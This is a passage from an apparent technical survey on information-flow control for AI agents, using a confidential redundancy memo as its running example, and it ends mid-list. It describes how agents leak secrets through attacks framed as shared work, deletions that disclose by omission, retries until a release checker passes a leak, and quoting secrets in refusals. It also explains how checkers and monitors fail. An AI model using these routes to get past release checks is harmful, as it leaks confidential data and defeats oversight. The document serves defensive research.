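2. The system adds the data to the conversation and joins the data's label to the conversation's label.
3. The model reads the conversation and writes a response, which gets the label of the whole conversation.
4. If the response asks to use a tool, the system first checks the labels against a policy. To send a text, every recipient must be one of its permitted readers.
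5. The tool's result gets the join of the labels on the request, its inputs and any stored data that the tool read.

Microsoft's example of Alex's unanswered mail shows how the list of readers shrinks.

| What the agent does | Permitted readers of anything it writes next |
|---|---|
| Receives Alex's request | Everyone |
| Reads Priya's message with the sales preview | Alex, Priya |
| Reads Marco's question | Alex |
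| Tries to send Marco a reply | Alex, so the agent may not send it on its own |

The restriction to Alex applies whatever the reply says, so "The figures will be out on Friday" and "Thanks, I'll get back to you" would both need approval. The restriction also depends on the order of the steps. If the agent had answered Marco before opening Priya's message, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out without approval.

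When a message fails the check, Microsoft's prototypes can ask the user to review it, and the dialog can show who would gain access. This resembles the duty to consult an official, except that the user may not be the right person to ask. Being able to read the sales preview doesn't give Alex the authority to release it early. The request should go to whoever controls the figures, as with the owners in Myers and Liskov's labels.

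Other systems also label a model's output by its inputs. *APPA* (2026) intersects lists of readers in the same way. *SPA* (2026) sends sensitive text to an isolated model that can't use tools, and gives the output the combined label of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that there is no better general assumption yet, because how labels should pass through a language model is an open problem.

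Systems differ more in how they treat data without a label. If Copilot uses only unlabelled content, its output has no label either, unless the application or a policy adds one. This is convenient but risky, since a file may be sensitive even though nobody has labelled it. Microsoft's prototypes can treat all data from tools that require a login as private. *APPA* lets unlabelled data through intermediate steps and records where it came from, so it doesn't block work before the label matters.

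### Keeping the secret out of the conversation

Fides improves on the basic scheme by keeping restricted data away from the main model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation's, Fides stores it under a name such as `#read_file_0` and shows the model only the name, so the conversation's label stays the same. If the model uses that name in a later request, Fides inserts the stored text with its original label.

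The agent can also ask a second, isolated model to work on stored text. Suppose it requests a summary of the Leeds memo. Fides stores the summary under a new name, with the memo's label joined to the conversation's. The main model can pass this summary to the HR director without seeing it, but a message to the booking agent that included it would fail the check. The main model could still write "Room for eight, Tuesday from two to four" from the user's request, because its own conversation does not contain the memo.

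If the main model needs the memo's text to decide what to do, it can open the stored copy, but the conversation then takes on the memo's label. The isolated model can avoid this by returning a very limited answer, such as yes or no, which a policy may treat more leniently.

Fides guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms into its output, but not what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent asks the isolated model whether the memo mentions redundancies and books a larger room when the answer is yes, the size of the booking reveals the answer. Costa and colleagues accept this gap to avoid requiring noninterference. *SPA* is stricter and adds the label of whatever information determined that a step would run.

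### Label creep and what it costs

Joined labels only become more restrictive, so label creep can start with a single file. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, one of which reads a secret file, and that call is equally likely to come at any point. The number of calls that run with the secret label ranges from 20, if the secret file is read first, to one, if it is read last, with an average of 10.5.

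Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They compared Fides with a basic agent that puts everything it reads into one conversation, using GPT-4o for both. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack. The last column is a simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
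|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Fides, no label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| Fides, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Checking labels halved the basic agent's success rate. Fides's rate fell much less, but it started lower, partly because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over the basic agent under label checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Current models are far more capable than either, so they would probably fail fewer tasks through such mistakes. But better models can't eliminate the whole loss, because some tasks break the policy no matter how well the agent performs them. Several banking tasks, for example, require the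 agent to follow instructions in a file that the policy treats as untrusted.

The table is only indirect evidence about confidential data. In these tests, Fides hid data because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and the travel tasks never broke the confidentiality rule. Confidentiality labels spread in the same way as trust labels, but the number of tasks they would block depends on how often an agent has to write to people who can't read its sources.

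Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked whether companies could avoid label creep by arranging their agents differently. They simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents working through tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a secret label. An agent that received labelled information kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers counted the share of calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one:

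> utility loss = tool calls with the secret label ÷ all tool calls

The baseline for each task was an ideal network, with direct links between agents that needed each other's results and no other links. With 4 secret calls out of 20, passing everything through a central coordinator, which picks up the label of everything it forwards, added about 5 percentage points to the loss. Arranging the agents in a ring added about 3. Across nine arrangements, the loss fell nearly consistently as the proportion of possible direct links rose (a rank correlation of −0.96).

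Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent had read less. But adding agents creates more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Giving all the secret tools to a few specialised agents helped as well. None of these measures eliminated the loss, even in the ideal network, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to declassify.

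The simulation contained no language models, and a call that runs under a secret label is not necessarily blocked. The figures therefore show how labels spread but don't measure how much work fails. The conclusion is still convincing, because no arrangement of agents can remove the label from an agent that has read the secret. At Leeds, a dedicated HR agent would keep the memo's label away from the agents that handle travel and invoices. But if the HR agent also had to book the room, its request would carry the memo's label, even if the text mentioned only a time and a number of seats.

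### Regenerating a text without the secret

One way to lower a label without a person's approval is to find out whether the secret was needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose keeping only the labels of sources that influenced the output. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a response using all the sources, and the system notes their joined label.
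2. For each less restrictive label, the system removes the sources that this label does not cover, and measures how well the model can still predict the response.
3. If the prediction is almost as good, the system accepts the smaller set and looks for a less restrictive label still.
4. The model writes a new response using only the sources that remain. The system discards the first response and gives the new one the joined label of those sources.

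The measure of prediction is *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds a text unsurprising. If the model gives the *n* words or word parts of the response the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

> perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)
>
> accept the smaller set if its perplexity − the perplexity with all sources ≤ λ

The tolerance λ is a number that the system's designer chooses.

Suppose the Leeds agent has the memo, a shared calendar and a list of rooms, and the booking agent may read the last two. If the first response is "Room for eight, Tuesday from two to four", the model can predict it almost as well from the calendar and the list alone, so the system removes the memo and writes the request again. If it is the Leeds summary, the model gives "31 per cent" a very low probability once the memo is removed, so the system keeps the memo and its label.

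The last step guarantees that the label is correct even if the system misjudged which sources mattered, because the new response can depend only on the sources the model used to write it. Malicious instructions in a removed document can't affect the new wording either. If the system removes a source needed for the answer, the answer gets worse but doesn't reveal that source.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, a 2023 model family. In the news test, the model answered questions from pairs of articles, one trusted and one not. The other test in the table used 40 short conversations in which an agent searched the web, email or a calendar. The third column shows how often the method found the right label when a less restrictive one was possible. The fourth shows how often, when it chose a less restrictive label, it had removed a source that the answer needed.

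| Test | Model size | Found the less restrictive label (%) | Wrongly removed a source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7 billion parameters | 56.7 | 22.7 |
| News articles | 70 billion parameters | 39.3 | 18.6 |
| Agent conversations | 7 billion parameters | 85.0 | 5.6 |
| Agent conversations | 70 billion parameters | 95.0 | 9.5 |

Without the final step, the method would have put too permissive a label on about a fifth of the news answers whose labels it relaxed. Both tests used labels for trust, not secrecy. A third test used invented social security numbers and dates of birth spread over 14 documents, each with its own label. For 86 per cent of the questions, the method picked exactly the right set of documents from more than 16,000 possible combinations. When asked which documents it had used, the larger model was right only 13 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent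 in the agent conversations. Newer models might narrow the gap further, but their answers would still give no guarantee.

The search takes little computation with two levels, since the system tests only one smaller set and writes one new response. With many separate lists of readers, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of documents in the worst case. If the system knows in advance who will receive the text, it can skip the search and give the model only what that recipient may read. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend their method for texts whose destination is not yet known.

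Secrets can still leak in two ways under this guarantee. First, it assumes that the user's prompt is safe to release, so an instruction such as "book a room for the Leeds redundancy meeting" could pass into the new response. Second, the system reads the secret when it decides whether a less restrictive label is possible. If recipients get a message only when the memo was irrelevant, they can infer from a missing message that it was relevant. This reveals little each time, but it still violates noninterference.

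### Measuring the flow inside the model

Siddiqui and colleagues remove whole documents, whereas *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of individual words. This would let a system track the salary in a document separately from the page number. A language model first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. *Geometric information flow* measures how much the model's next output word would reveal about a small random change to the embeddings of a chosen passage. If changing the embeddings doesn't affect the next word's probabilities, the flow is zero.

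The exact amount is too expensive to compute, so Štorek and colleagues use a formula that approximates the model near its current input:

> flow score = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*), where *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*F* *W* *J*

Here τ is the size of the random change and *I* is the identity matrix. *J* describes how a small change to the passage affects the model's internal state, and *W* turns that state into a score for each possible next word. *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how much the resulting probabilities respond to a change in those scores, where *p* is the list of probabilities.

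The researchers proved that this score does not underestimate the true flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. The proof relies on a mild assumption about how smoothly the model behaves near its input, and they checked it in the proof assistant Lean. In practice, the system estimates a simpler version of the score and uses it to rank the words in the input.

To test whether the ranking helps detect leaks, Štorek and colleagues used records of agents completing tasks on shopping, Reddit and software-development sites. For each action, they calculated what share of the highest-ranked input words the benchmark had marked as private. A high share should indicate a leak. They measured success by the chance that a run with a leak would score higher than a run without one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over six models, this chance rose from 0.64 with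 the top 5 words to 0.75 with the top 50. A method based on the model's attention, its internal weighting of input words, scored 0.54 to 0.57.

The same score was much better at detecting malicious instructions, with results of 0.75 to 0.91 on one benchmark and 0.84 to 0.92 on another. An injected instruction usually changes what the agent does, which may make its influence easier to see than that of one private detail in a long message. For confidentiality, the ranking is useful for choosing which passages a reviewer should examine, but a result of 0.75 is too low to justify releasing or withholding a text based on the ranking alone.

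Computing the score requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't have for most commercial models. Štorek and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy. They tested this on malicious instructions, so we don't yet know whether it holds for leaks.

### Does little influence mean little disclosure?

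Both methods assume that a text need not carry the label of a source that hardly influenced it. That is reasonable only if such a text also reveals little about the source, and this condition can fail in several ways.

The simplest problem is repetition between sources. Suppose that 37 of 120 staff will go, and that this figure appears in both the Leeds memo and a finance spreadsheet. Removing either one alone does not change the summary, so a test that removes one source at a time would show no influence from either, even though the summary reveals the figure. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this mistake by writing the final text from the sources that remain. If they remove the memo, the summary keeps the spreadsheet's label. It still reveals a fact from the memo, but only to people who could have read it in the spreadsheet.

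Another problem is that perplexity is an average, so in a long text it barely changes when one word part becomes much less likely. Suppose a response has 20 word parts, each with a probability of 0.8, giving a perplexity of 1.25. Without the memo, the probability of one of them, the "31" in "31 per cent", drops to 0.001. The perplexity rises by 0.50 to 1.75. This increase is well above the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in the agent conversations, so the response keeps the memo's label. In a response of 200 word parts, the same drop raises the perplexity by only 0.04, so the system would remove the label even though the response contains the memo's most sensitive figure. Sending the original response with its label changed would therefore be unsafe, though it would be safe to send text regenerated without the memo.

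Geometric information flow has a similar weakness when a model is almost certain to copy text. If there are only two possible next words, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the influence score is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when the words are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the passage has the same effect in both cases on the scores used to compute these probabilities, its measured influence is about 250 times smaller in the second. Yet a model that is almost certain to copy "37" from the memo reveals the number more reliably than one that might have written something else.

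In this two-word case, certainty lowers the influence of every input word by the same factor, so the ranking for that output word doesn't change. Treating a low score as proof that a passage did not leak is dangerous, because the mathematical guarantee covers only very small changes to the input. A recipient of the Leeds summary learns the difference between 37 and 12 redundancies, which is not a small change in this sense.

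Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment. The comment named a neighbour, Mr. Whittaker, but left out a home address from the notes. The method gave the address a flow of zero, while attention attributed 9 per cent of the output to it. They present the ability to certify zero flow as an advantage over attention. The score is right about the text of the address, but someone could still find the street by looking up Mr. Whittaker, so the address is a derived fact that could have leaked through his name.

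A source can also strongly influence a rewrite while disclosing little. If a confidential style guide requires the agent to write in German, it affects every word of the reply but reveals almost nothing except the choice of language. A label based on influence would then be stricter than necessary.

Influence scores can therefore help a reviewer decide where to look, but they can't justify a lower label for a text that the model wrote with the secret in its context. A lower label can be justified if the model generates the text again without access to the secret, except for what the decision to regenerate it reveals. This works for the room request, which the agent can write from the calendar. It doesn't work for the Leeds summary, because an agent without the memo would have nothing to summarise. The summary has to keep the memo's label until someone with authority over the closure plan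 and the medical information approves its contents.

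## A second model as the release checker

A busy agent may send hundreds of messages a day, too many for the memo's owners to easily approve by hand. A company can instead use a *release checker*, a component that decides whether a text may go to a given recipient. The checker is often a second language model.

### Why the writing agent is a poor judge

The simplest arrangement has no second model and tells the privileged agent to keep the memo secret. Privacy instructions reduce leaks, but the agent decides whether an instruction applies while reading a conversation that includes the recipient's messages, so the recipient can influence the decision.

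*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* shows how an elaborate instruction failed in this way. An earlier project had generated the instruction by pitting simulated attackers against simulated defenders. It requires an agent that receives a request for information to check who sent it, ask the data's owner for consent and wait for a reply. The agent leaked at most 3.0 per cent of the sensitive items under the kinds of attack the earlier project had found. The researchers then tried three new kinds of request that resembled routine office work. The agent did not treat these as requests for information, so it never started the consent procedure, and it leaked between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent of the items. The agent leaked less against all three when it was given a simpler version of the instruction.

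An agent can also leak a secret while trying to protect it. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 52 of 895 adversarial trials ended with a protected value in the agent's final answer. In 27 of those, the agent refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal.

Something similar happens when a user withdraws a detail while drafting. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6, and found that about half of the finished texts mentioned the edit. One real example is a comment in a computer file saying that the assistant had removed a password, followed by the password. A reader who saw only the finished text could recover the withdrawn item in about 13 per cent of cases. Even when told that its whole reply would go to the recipient, the model left such remarks in 36.4 per cent of texts. Deleting the sentence about the edit afterwards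 worked much better, cutting the number of texts that gave the item away from 303 to 24 out of 1,239. This is a good reason to check a text after the agent has written it.

### How FlowSeal checks a message

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proposes FlowSeal, a system that moves the release decision out of the agent's conversation. Before the agent starts work, the data's owner or an automatic process registers each sensitive record with its text, owner and permitted recipients. The automatic process takes this information from sources such as an email's sender field or a document's access list, so no model has to infer who owns each record.

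When the agent writes a summary from several records, FlowSeal registers it as a *derived record* with the joined labels of its sources. If the company registered the closure plan and the medical leave separately, a summary of both would again need both owners' permission.

Ordinary code then intercepts every call to a tool that writes or shares data:

1. The code reads the destination and the proposed text from the call.
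2. If the owner has listed the destination as trusted, the code sends the text. If the destination is on a list of banned recipients, it refuses.
3. For any other destination, the code looks up the protected records that this recipient may not receive. If there are none, it sends the text.
4. Otherwise, it gives those records and the proposed text to a separate language model, and sends the text only if the model answers SAFE.

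The checker must answer BLOCKED if the text reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record, or derives from one in any other way. It gives no reasons, because an explanation could itself leak the secret. If a message is blocked, the agent can rewrite it or ask the owner for permission.

The checker never receives the conversation, so a recipient can't use it to argue for an exception. But an agent may copy the recipient's words into its own message, which the checker does process. FlowSeal's threat model excludes hidden instructions that reach the checker this way.

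### A proof with an exception

FlowSeal comes with a confidentiality theorem. In plain words:

> The agent can write a text *c* that derives from a protected record to an outside destination *d* only if declassify(*c*, *d*) wrongly returns SAFE.

Every write passes through the interceptor. Once the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes carries a label too restrictive for an outside destination, so its writes can reach one only if the checker answers SAFE.

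The theorem shows that persuading the agent is not enough to obtain a secret, because the text must still pass the checker. This helps a company decide which component to test. But the theorem doesn't limit how often the checker is wrong, and it would hold even if the checker answered SAFE to everything.

The theorem also covers only registered records. In one test, FlowSeal released a health detail without violating the theorem, because nobody had registered the detail.

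FlowSeal also depends on how the company classifies its tools. Its algorithm lets tools classed as "reading" run first and examines only what they return. A web search would naturally be classed as reading, but a search for "redundancy law 37 of 120 staff Leeds" sends the secret to the search provider. To prevent this, the company would have to class every tool that sends text outside the company as a writing tool.

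Retries add to the risk. In one published example, an agent wrote a vague version of a protected text and asked the checker for a ruling before posting it. The checker answered SAFE, then blocked the text when the agent tried to post it. The second answer prevented a leak, but the disagreement shows that a rejected agent might succeed by trying again. If the checker wrongly passed 2 per cent of leaking texts, and its errors were independent, an agent that tried five versions would have a 9.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of getting at least one through. Limiting retries would reduce the risk.

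A correct refusal can also reveal information, as in the earlier case of the booking agent that asked what the meeting was about. Suppose a database has reported that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cal is 90,000, and someone now asks for the highest salary between Ann and Ben. An answer below 90,000 would reveal that Cal earns 90,000, so the database refuses. But if it refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals the same thing. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) avoids this with *simulatable auditing*, which decides whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows. FlowSeal's checker can't work this way because it has to read the secret to decide.

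### Disclosure by omission

An agent can also confirm a secret without writing it. Suppose a shared page lists Leeds, Hull, Derby and Plymouth as sites that may lose jobs, and a colleague asks the agent to delete the wrong entries. The agent deletes three and leaves Leeds. If all four were equally likely beforehand, this edit releases two bits of information, enough to identify the site.

A check that looks for secrets in the agent's words would find none, because the information is in the choice of what to delete. In the tests of FlowSeal, requests of this kind extracted between 54.7 and 75.6 per cent of the sensitive items from agents with the three automatically generated instructions, more than any other attack did. With FlowSeal, the rate was 2.3 per cent.

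To recognise such a disclosure, a checker needs to see the page as it would look after the edit. Some tools send only a command such as "delete row 3", which contains nothing to compare with the memo. For these tools, the interceptor would have to give the checker the page before and after the change. An agent can avoid the problem by treating every entry the same way, for example by leaving or deleting them all, since its action then does not depend on which one is true.

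### What the tests found

The researchers compared FlowSeal with five prompt-based defences. They took 105 scenarios from the project that had generated the consent instructions and ran each three times. The table's middle columns give the average percentage of sensitive items leaked under the three new attacks. The last column gives the percentage of harmless tasks completed, such as providing general advice that needs no private information.

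| Defence | Requests framed as shared work | Omission | Request and disclosure in separate channels | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent instruction | 31.8 | 54.7 | 13.3 | 75.9 |
| Consent instruction with fixed steps | 52.2 | 75.6 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Stricter version of the fixed steps | 51.8 | 69.7 | 39.7 | 60.7 |
| General privacy instruction | 89.9 | 67.7 | 43.8 | 56.8 |
| Model that filters outgoing text | 62.2 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 25.1 |
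| FlowSeal | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 72.4 |

FlowSeal's leak rate was between 0 and 0.3 per cent under the earlier project's own attacks, 0.5 per cent on 378 scenarios adapted from the PrivacyLens benchmark, and 3.3 per cent on 571 from the ConVerse benchmark. It completed nearly as many harmless tasks as the best alternative.

The defence in the fifth row also has a language model judge outgoing text, but it let more than half of the items leak and blocked most of the harmless work. Adding a second model therefore doesn't guarantee protection. The researchers attribute the poor utility to the defence's lack of information about where the text came from. Checking is easier in FlowSeal because its checker can compare the text with the records it must protect.

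The researchers also removed parts of FlowSeal one at a time, using requests framed as shared work.

| Version | Items leaked (%) | Harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| No privacy guidance for the agent | 8.8 | 74.4 |
| No interceptor | 28.4 | 81.2 |
| Checker replaced by "always SAFE" | 24.9 | 79.4 |
| Checker replaced by "always BLOCKED" | 1.3 | 0.0 |

FlowSeal describes the agent's guidance as not critical to security, but leakage rose from 0.5 to 8.8 per cent without it. The agent probably submitted more drafts containing secrets, and the checker missed some of them. The 8.8 per cent figure is more realistic for a company that expects its agents to ignore guidance at times.

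The last row is odd because a checker that always blocks can never wrongly return SAFE, so under the theorem nothing should leak. Either the model that counted leaks miscounted, or some text left by a route the checker did not guard. Replacing the counting model changed the complete system's result from 0.5 to as much as 1.0 per cent, so differences of this size may be measurement error.

FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was appropriate. In another test, the data's owner agreed whenever the agent asked for permission. Agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7 per cent of the authorised items, partly because they asked for permission less often. Under four of the other defences, agents delivered 61.0 to 85.6 per cent.

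The agents in the main tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, which is well behind current models. The designers identify paraphrases as the main cause of missed leaks, and a newer checker would probably recognise more of them. The designers also tested requests involving omission on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where leakage was 34.7 per cent with a rival checker and zero with FlowSeal. The rival only gave advice, which the agent could ignore. This test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

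### The Leeds summary in front of the checker

Suppose the company has registered the memo and the booking agent is neither trusted nor banned. The table applies FlowSeal's written rule to five possible messages.

| Proposed text | Verdict the rule requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Leeds summary | BLOCKED | It summarises the memo |
| "There will be staffing changes at one site" | BLOCKED | It is vague but still derived from the memo |
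| "A soundproof room with a seat for the union representative" | BLOCKED, if the agent added these details because of the memo | They hint at a dispute over jobs |
| "Room for eight, Tuesday from two to four" | SAFE | The details come from the request and the calendar |
| "Please use the Leeds conference room" | SAFE, if the user asked for that room | It shares a word with the memo but reveals none of its facts |

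The summary should be an easy case, though the checker has to calculate that 37 of 120 is 31 per cent. The request for a soundproof room is harder, because the checker receives only the memo and the message, not the agent's reason for asking. The checker could also wrongly block the message about the conference room, since FlowSeal sometimes rejects harmless messages that mention a protected record without revealing its contents.

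The rule also blocks summaries that the memo's owner would allow. Suppose the HR director is willing to tell the caterers that a site will be busy in early March. That fact derives from the memo, so the checker must block it. FlowSeal handles permission only for whole records, so to share that fact, the director would have to authorise the caterers to receive the memo itself.

FlowSeal's checker therefore detects derivation but does not determine which derived facts are harmless. Someone has to specify which facts are permitted, as with Sabelfeld and Myers's escape hatches. A checker could then look for anything in the message beyond the date, duration and number of seats. The typed releases in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* do not require a model to judge prose.

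### Checking labels instead of text

In Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues describe, a policy engine separate from the language model checks the labels, so the same labels and policy always produce the same decision. *APPA* describes Fides in the same way, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* wrongly says that Fides leaves all enforcement to the model.

Fides decides by labels, while FlowSeal lets a model make exceptions after reading the text. If the main model has opened the memo, Fides blocks both the Leeds summary and the room request. FlowSeal can let the room request through, but its checker may also pass a leak. The FlowSeal paper reports no tests of Fides, so its results don't show which system would leak less in practice.

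A second model can also work before the agent writes anything. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one to identify which parts of an agent's history matter for its next step. The system hides the other parts and gives the output only the labels of what remains. Hiding the wrong part can spoil the answer but can't leak the hidden text, as with the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, whereas a mistaken SAFE from FlowSeal's checker releases the secret.

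### Patterns and similarity scores

Simpler detectors are faster and cheaper to run than a language model. A pattern-based detector looks for names, card numbers or other recognisable strings, so it would probably let the Leeds summary through. A similarity-based detector compares the text's embedding with the protected record's and blocks the text if the two are too close. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues that similarity scores are unreliable for short or restructured texts, although it does not test them. A reply of "yes" to the question "Is it Leeds?" has little in common with the memo but still discloses the site.

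Zhang, Jiang and Zhang compared a language model with a pattern scanner on 375 texts that two people had also checked for remarks about edits. The language model had a kappa of 0.84 and the scanner 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *AgentLeak*, too, finding most of the leaks in the small breakdown required a language model.

Patterns are still worth using for passwords and account numbers, where the exact string is the secret. FlowSeal suggests running a pattern check before calling the model, which would save time and catch simple leaks that the model might overlook.

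### Human approval and fatigue

Unlike FlowSeal's checker, a person with authority over the memo can decide which facts are harmless, but it is hard to get that person to read the message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

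Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also dangerous in themselves, whereas a summary that leaks data can look ordinary. The classifier's 89 per cent figure therefore does not carry over to summaries.

Other studies found similar inattention. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver work, so a system should not treat them as evidence of what users want.

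Letting people set standing rules in advance may not make them better at stopping excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who were not software professionals supervise a simulated agent that sometimes did more than its user had asked. People who approved each action separately let through about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, while those who first set rules let through about 60 per cent. Most of the rule-setters had chosen "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never", so they still had to decide case by case, and they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

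The closest evidence on releasing text comes from *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), in which 300 people wrote a message, such as a reply to a friend, and then compared it with an agent's draft that contained sensitive details. Nearly half (48.0 per cent) preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. If all of them had sent the agent's version, the rate of harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7 to 55.0 per cent. Many participants judged the drafts on tone or wording. The researchers did not mention privacy until people had chosen, so a reviewer whose job is to look for leaks should do better.

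These results favour asking people less often and about more specific releases. FlowSeal contacts the owner only when the agent requests permission to share a protected record. The single-message permissions in *Agent libOS* expire on use and leave the source's label unchanged. *APPA* limits each approval to one exact call, whether the approval comes from a person, a fixed rule or a second model. A careless approval then releases one text instead of opening the source to every later request.

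The prompt should also state what the message would disclose, as in "This message tells the booking agent that a northern site will cut 31 per cent of its staff", so that the HR director can strike it out. A prompt that asks only "Allow the agent to contact room booking?" gives the director no reason to refuse.

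## Typed answers and limits on reuse

Release checkers and human reviewers both have to judge prose, which can disclose the same fact in many ways. A company can avoid much of this work by using a *typed release*, an answer whose form is fixed in advance. If the booking agent accepts only a date and a room size, the privileged agent has no field for mentioning the job cuts. A designer can also count the answers that fit the form and calculate the most that one answer could leak.

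### How much an answer can carry

The *capacity* of a form is the largest amount of information it can leak, whatever the recipient believed beforehand. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input:

> capacity in bits = log₂ (number of different answers the recipient could receive)

For a language model that chooses its words partly at random, this figure is an upper limit.

| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Capacity (bits) |
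|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or "can't tell" | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| A whole number from 0 to 120 | 121 | 6.9 |
| A date in the next year | 365 | 8.5 |
| 100 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | up to about 1,661 |

Real prose carries far less than 1,661 bits, because most strings of tokens make no sense. But the secrets in the Leeds memo take up only about 24 bits, which is enough to pick one site out of four, one date in a year, one number of job losses and one name from a staff of 120.

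The limit holds even if nobody knows what else the recipient has read. Mestel (2019) explains in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that a form with *N* possible answers can multiply the recipient's average chance of guessing a secret by at most *N*. The same limit applies to the gain functions of Alvim and colleagues, and to any other secret connected with the one the agent read. So a yes or no about the closure can also reveal at most one bit about Anna Reyes's illness.

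The one-bit limit is an average over the possible answers, so a single answer can reveal much more. Suppose all 121 counts are equally likely and the recipient asks, "Is it 37?" A "yes" raises the chance of a right guess from 1 in 121 to certainty, a gain of 6.92 bits, while a "no" raises it only to 1 in 120. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the chance is 2 in 121, double what it was. The limit therefore holds on average, but it doesn't protect the company when the answer is "yes".

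Shannon's older measure, mutual information, can make a leak look even smaller. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) uses it to calculate that checking one guess against a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The same check leaks one bit if a right and a wrong guess are equally likely. In Mestel's example of how the measure can mislead, a system that reveals the whole secret one time in eight looks fairly secure because seven eighths of the uncertainty remains on average.

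Capacity also grows with repetition. Seven yes-or-no answers have 128 possible combinations, enough to identify any of the 121 counts. This may be why a series of closed questions was the most effective attack in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Mestel proves that in a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the total leak grows either in proportion to time or only with its logarithm. The leak can grow in proportion to time when an agent answers a new question every day, but it grows only logarithmically when the agent sends a single fixed notice on a day that depends on the secret. After 1,023 days there are 1,024 possible histories, including one with no notice, so the timing has leaked at most 10 bits.

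The list of options must not depend on the secret either. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) outlines a design, not yet built, in which one agent holds the secrets but has no network access, and a second has network access but no secrets. The second agent sends a menu of *N* options and the first replies with its choice, so the reply reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, however much the first agent has read. If the booking agent offers eight free dates, the reply carries at most 3 bits. If the agent holding the secrets wrote the menu, one option could be "Leeds redundancies, 37 of 120", and the menu would leak the secret before anyone chose.

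A structured format such as JSON does not by itself limit how much information an answer can carry, because a field can contain free text. A booking form with a date, a room size and a box for notes can carry whatever fits in the notes.

### Typed answers in Fides

When the isolated model in Fides answers a question about a hidden document, the main model can specify the form of the answer, and the software enforces it with *constrained decoding*, which rules out every token that would break the form. Costa and colleagues rank the forms by how much information they can carry:

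> yes or no ⊑ one item from a list ⊑ free text

The symbol ⊑ means "can carry no more than". Fides adds an answer's form to its usual label, so an answer might be labeled (HR director only, yes or no). A policy can then let a yes or no through as an escape hatch, in the sense of delimited release, and still block free text from the same source.

One of their examples is a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them proposes a meeting:

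1. Fides fetches the emails and hides them from the main model.
2. The isolated model answers yes or no: is there a meeting request?
3. The main model opens only that answer.
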